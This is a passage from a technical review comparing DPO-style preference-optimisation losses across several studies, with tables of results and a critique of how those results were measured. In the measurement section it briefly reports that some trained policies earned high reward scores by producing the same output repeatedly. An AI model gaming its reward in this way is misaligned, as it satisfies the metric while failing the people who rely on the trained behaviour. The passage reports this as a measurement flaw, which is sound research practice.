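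In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in more than 3,500 runs. For each algorithm, they tried three values for each of three settings. Their version of DPO collects new preferences during training.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) includes a smaller test of SimPO against DPO on an 8B model. The chosen answers came from a 3B model and the rejected ones from a 1.5B model. The hyperparameter search for SimPO covered four combinations of β and margin, four learning rates and two data set sizes.

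Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics problems, with five runs per variant at 1.5B parameters. Li used default settings instead of tuning each variant, so the comparison equalises the code and data but not how well each variant is tuned.

The table gives win rates for Gorbatovski and Spangher, and accuracy or average scores for the other two. Scores are comparable only within a row.

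| Study and test | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 | 15.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Spangher and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 69 | 69 | – | – |
| Spangher and colleagues, Anthropic dialogues | 69 | 51 | – | – |
| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, average of 11 tests | 63.4 | – | 62.4 | – |
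| Li, school mathematics, Qwen 1.5B | 49.8 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| Li, school mathematics, Qwen 7B | 83.9 | 81.4 | 85.8 | – |

No alternative beats DPO in every test. SimPO's 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, SimPO trails DPO by one point overall, mostly because of AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 28.4 to DPO's 36.1. Without that test, the gap is 0.3 points. In earlier papers, SimPO had often beaten DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

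IPO tied with DPO on summaries and lost by 18 points on dialogues, which is consistent with the mixed results for its constant target elsewhere. Spangher and colleagues also tested two related methods, DRO and SLiC. DRO fits a squared loss to the reward of a single answer, and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin. Both did worse than DPO. DRO won 61% on summaries and 58% on dialogues, and SLiC won 48% and 52%.

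#### Pairs against single answers

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, the alternatives do about as well as DPO or worse. The clearest difference was between losses that depend on the gap between two answers, such as DPO, IPO and SimPO, and losses that train each answer separately, such as Cal-DPO. On the 8B Llama model and on Mistral-7B, all four gap-based losses beat all four of the others on every measure. On the 3B model, neither group was clearly better.

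Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that single-answer losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, which doesn't change the ranking. They tested only fixed data sets, whereas the Kimi loss and A\*-PO, which also train on single answers, learn from new answers during training.

#### What Li's null result can show

Li found no variant significantly better than DPO at 1.5B parameters after correcting for multiple comparisons. Conservative DPO scored 50.7 and a distributionally robust version 50.9, against 49.8 for DPO. But DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, and even a 4.1-point lead for another variant, ORPO, was not significant. The experiment therefore can't rule out gains of two or three points. The problems also have known answers, so there was probably little disagreement for a robust loss to correct.

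A software fault also gave many runs the same data order regardless of their random seed, which adds further doubt. Li fixed the fault and retrained a few of the methods. IPO averaged 52.2 and DPO 49.1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 over three runs, so IPO's lead at this size may be real. At 7B, however, DPO was ahead by 2.5 points.

SimPO's poor score at 1.5B may be due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, so the margin is met only when the typical token of the chosen answer is about 148 times as probable as that of the rejected one. With the settings tried in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the factor is between 1.3 and 1.7. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why SimPO's two settings are hard to choose and proposes a loss with a single setting, taken from the distribution of reward gaps in the data. Yet SimPO had the highest score in Li's 7B comparison, so results at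 one model size may not hold at another.

None of the four studies includes REBEL, ODPO or MMPO. They provide more evidence on constant margins and constant targets than on losses that use the strength of each preference.

### Problems with the measurements

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors were equally likely on every pair, a true win rate of w would appear as 0.3 + 0.4w, and every difference between methods would shrink to 40% of its real size. With 200 prompts, chance also moves each win rate by about three points. The reward scores were also unreliable on their own, because some policies earned high rewards by producing the same output repeatedly.

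Correcting for answer length can change which method scores higher, as it did between REBEL and APA on AlpacaEval 2. Between REBEL's first and second Llama-3 rounds, the uncorrected score rose by 6.7 points and the corrected score by only 1.7, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

MT-bench has only 80 questions. When Sun and colleagues followed two training runs with three repetitions each, the true judge's scores rose clearly, but the MT-bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend. This is another reason to discount small leads on MT-bench, such as MMPO's over DPO on UltraFeedback.

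Tuning can raise a score more than switching to a new loss does. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to two losses that had none and tuned it, which raised one loss's AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.5 points and the other's by 8.3. Many of the leads reported for new methods are smaller than these gains, so a carefully tuned new method can beat an older one with default settings even if the losses are equally good.

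Many robustness tests flip labels at random, but real disagreement is concentrated on close pairs. If half the pairs in a data set resemble the clear pair and half resemble the close pair, the less popular answer gets 5% of the labels on clear pairs and 40% on close ones, or 22.5% overall. Random flips at a rate of 22.5% would affect both kinds of pair equally.

A method designed for random flips can do well in such a test and still distort real preferences. For example, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 22.5% and unlimited labels would give the close pair a gap of 0.76 instead of 0.4 and widen the clear pair's gap without limit.

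### What researchers measured directly

The table separates direct measurements from claims that researchers mostly infer from benchmark scores, because a higher win rate doesn't show why a method works.

| Claimed benefit | Direct measurement | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Better calibration | MMPO had a lower calibration error than DPO on human preference data | That the policy learned how strong each preference is |
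| Gaps of the right size | REBEL's regression error stayed fairly low in training, and MMPO's gaps on held-out pairs stayed moderate | That the gaps match what people prefer |
| Tolerance of wrong labels | Robust DPO and FA-DPO did well with simulated flips of the kind they assume | That they correct natural labelling mistakes |
| Protection against falling probabilities | The KL term in reward distillation reduced the fall for both answers | That this accounts for the better answers |
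| Adjustment for annotator noise | A predicted noise scale had almost no correlation with real disagreement, yet the policy using it beat DPO | That UNM-DPO's learned scale measures noise |
| Robustness to new preferences | Robust versions of REBEL ranked more pairs correctly on a second data set | That their policies write better answers for new users |

The central claim for the regression methods is that the policy learns the size of each reward gap, and NVIDIA's experiment would be a good place to test this. The judge's scores define the true gaps, so researchers could compare them with the policy's implicit gaps on new pairs. Average reward and win rate can't replace this comparison, because a policy can win most comparisons even if all its gaps are far too wide.
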